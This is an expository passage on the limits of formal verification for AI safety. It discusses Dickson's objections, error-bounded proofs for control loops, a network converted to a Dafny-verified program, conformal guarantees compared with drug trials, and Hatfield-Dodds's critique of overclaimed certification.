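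In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that formal proofs need a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like one. He adds that even with such rules, accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get.

The first objection is too strong for many control loops. A proof with an error bound does not need complete rules, because the bound covers whatever the model leaves out. The carriage theorem holds whether friction, dust or an uneven rail causes the error, provided the total error never exceeds 0.05. The theorem also needs only a range for the starting position.

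The objection is stronger when nobody can list the variables that matter. Because the glucose networks that Kushner and colleagues studied had no information about meals, they learned that insulin raises glucose. A world model for an AI system that advises millions of people would be missing far more variables, and no experiment could cover its validity domain with samples.

According to Longterm Wiki, a reference website, the most advanced verification results are for networks orders of magnitude smaller than the leading AI models. These results also cover only limited properties, such as whether small changes to an input alter the output.

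Supporters of formal guarantees have an answer to the problem of size. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method converted the network into a Python program that does the same thing, and the researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the program adds any numbers correctly. If this worked for larger networks, the verifier could analyse a readable program instead of the network. But mathematics defines addition completely, so the example does not address Dickson's point about the physical world. Translating a plant model into Python would preserve any errors in how it describes the plant.

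The same talk proposes that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports a weaker kind of evidence than a proof, because safety figures for drugs come largely from clinical trials. Those figures resemble conformal guarantees more than theorems about a model of the body. They apply to patients like those in the trial, much as a conformal bound applies to runs like those in the calibration set.

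Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a position between the two. He is not against formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but he says many papers claim substantially more than they show. Work on neural plant models somewhat supports this criticism. A reader who saw only the words "certified" and "formal guarantees" next to photographs of a robot could easily conclude that the proof was about the robot rather than a neural network model of it.

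Some researchers, including Pan and colleagues, handle an inaccurate model by updating it while the machine runs. Engineers can also change the machine so that a simple model fits it. Digital chips, for example, keep the voltages for 0 and 1 far apart, so a proof about the logic usually holds for the physical chip, although engineers still verify only parts of a chip this way. A solid mechanical stop at 0.55 metres would keep the carriage within its limit even if the plant network were wrong.
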